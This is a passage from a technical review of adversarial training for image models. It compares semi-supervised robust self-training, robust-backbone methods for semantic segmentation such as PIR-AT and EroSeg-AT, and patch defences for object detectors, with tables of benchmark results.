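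Better semi-supervised learning seems to make the defence stronger. Robust self-training kept 42.94% accuracy under attack when Zhang and colleagues used pseudo-labels from the ordinary supervised classifier, and 50.68% when Ye and colleagues used pseudo-labels from FixMatch. The two experiments also used different networks, but when Zhang and colleagues switched the source of WSCAT's pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher to the supervised classifier, its combined score for clean and attacked accuracy fell from 59.40 to 54.88. Jo, Kim and Suh also found that a better auxiliary model made their defended classifier more robust.

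### Segmentation models and robust backbones

Early adversarially trained segmentation models like DDC-AT seemed robust until stronger attacks, such as the SEA ensemble, reduced their accuracy to zero. Croce and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to the difficulty of attacking so many pixels at once. Training with attacks of two or three steps doesn't make a segmentation model much more robust, although two steps and 50 epochs are enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier.

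More steps and epochs solve the problem but take a lot of compute, because a k-step attack multiplies the compute needed for training by k + 1. PIR-AT, a method from Croce and colleagues, needs less. It starts from a backbone already adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs, adds a new segmentation head, and then adversarially trains the whole network.

The next table compares the two starting points for a UPerNet on Pascal VOC, tested with SEA. Training compute is relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training and excludes backbone pretraining.

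| Backbone at the start | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean mIoU | Pixel accuracy, 4/255 | mIoU, 4/255 | mIoU, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
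| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5 | 88.6 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the model with the ordinary backbone fails completely, while the one with the robust backbone reaches an mIoU of 60.8. With five steps, the robust backbone gives about the same result as the ordinary one with a sixth of the compute. Clean mIoU falls by only about two points, much less than accuracy falls in CIFAR-10 classification, although Croce and colleagues trained with perturbations of 4/255 and Ye and colleagues with perturbations of up to 10/255.

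On Pascal VOC, the ordinary backbone caught up with the robust one without extra images when it was trained for six times as long. The robust backbone had already learned from more than a million attacked photographs, but much of its benefit there is saved training time, so its success does not by itself show that robustness needs more data. On the harder ADE20K dataset, the robust backbone stayed ahead after the same 128 epochs, with an mIoU of 17.2 at 4/255 and 31.7 on clean images, compared with 12.8 and 26.1 for the ordinary backbone.

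More recent work has changed the attack used in training. EroSeg-AT, the method in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, first attacks correctly labelled pixels with a confidence below 0.8. It then raises this limit at each step t:

τ(t) = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t)

The limit is 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack spreads from uncertain pixels to confident ones. It also gives objects more weight than background. These are the results for a DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC at 8/255, with seven attack steps in training:

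| Training | Clean mIoU | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.23 | 8.60 | 5.50 |
| Attacked with PGD | 65.84 | 38.01 | 25.13 |
| EroSeg-AT | 71.49 | 39.88 | 26.59 |

EroSeg-AT recovers more than half of the clean mIoU lost to PGD training, but improves mIoU by only 1.5 points under the longer attack. Its mIoU falls by 13 points between 10 and 20 steps, so the remaining 26.59 is probably well above what SEA would leave. Longer attacks can expose much weaker robustness, as when Gu and colleagues' PSPNet, trained with three-step PGD, nearly failed at 100 steps.

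Both PIR-AT and EroSeg-AT learn from fully labelled images. Croce and colleagues say that unlabelled data has helped classifiers and might help segmentation, but they did not test this. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published semi-supervised adversarial training as a defence for segmentation. The closest method is *SegMatch*, which attacks unlabelled images during consistency training. It is meant to improve segmentation of clean images, on the reasoning that a model that resists attacks may also generalise better.

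The robust self-training loss could be extended to segmentation fairly easily by averaging both terms over pixels, but it is less clear whether it would work as well. Missing labels made little difference on SVHN because the pseudo-labels were good, while a segmentation model's pseudo-labels are least reliable along object edges.

### Detectors

Robust backbones seem to matter even more in detection. *PBCAT* (2025), a method for defending detectors against patches and other physical attacks, describes an adversarially trained backbone as a requirement for successful adversarial training. This requirement limits which detectors developers can defend. Robust versions of ResNet-50 are freely available, but none exist for the custom backbones of recent YOLO detectors.

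In the PBCAT experiments, detectors started from a robust ImageNet backbone and trained on COCO for 48 epochs. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 under a patch attack optimised with PGD. The middle row shows an earlier method that trains on small changes to the whole image.

| Training | All classes | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| Whole-image adversarial training | 30.7 | 30.1 |
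| PBCAT | 37.8 | 34.5 |

Training against whole-image perturbations gives considerable protection from patches. PBCAT adds another 7 points over all classes but takes 29% to 50% longer to train, depending on the detector.

*LipSSD* (2026), another approach to robust detection, limits how much a one-stage detector's output can change for a given change in the image. Detection has no accepted equivalent of AutoAttack, so there is no single score for identifying the best robust detector.

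Semi-supervised adversarial training is probably missing from detection as well. Many semi-supervised detectors use a ResNet-50, so a robust backbone would be easy to find, but the loss would need more work than in segmentation. Classifiers and segmentation models output predictions in a fixed order, which makes clean and attacked outputs simple to compare. A detector may return 12 boxes for the clean image and 300 for the attacked one, so the stability term would need a rule for pairing them. If pseudo-boxes are missing, adversarial training could also teach the detector to ignore the objects without boxes even more reliably.
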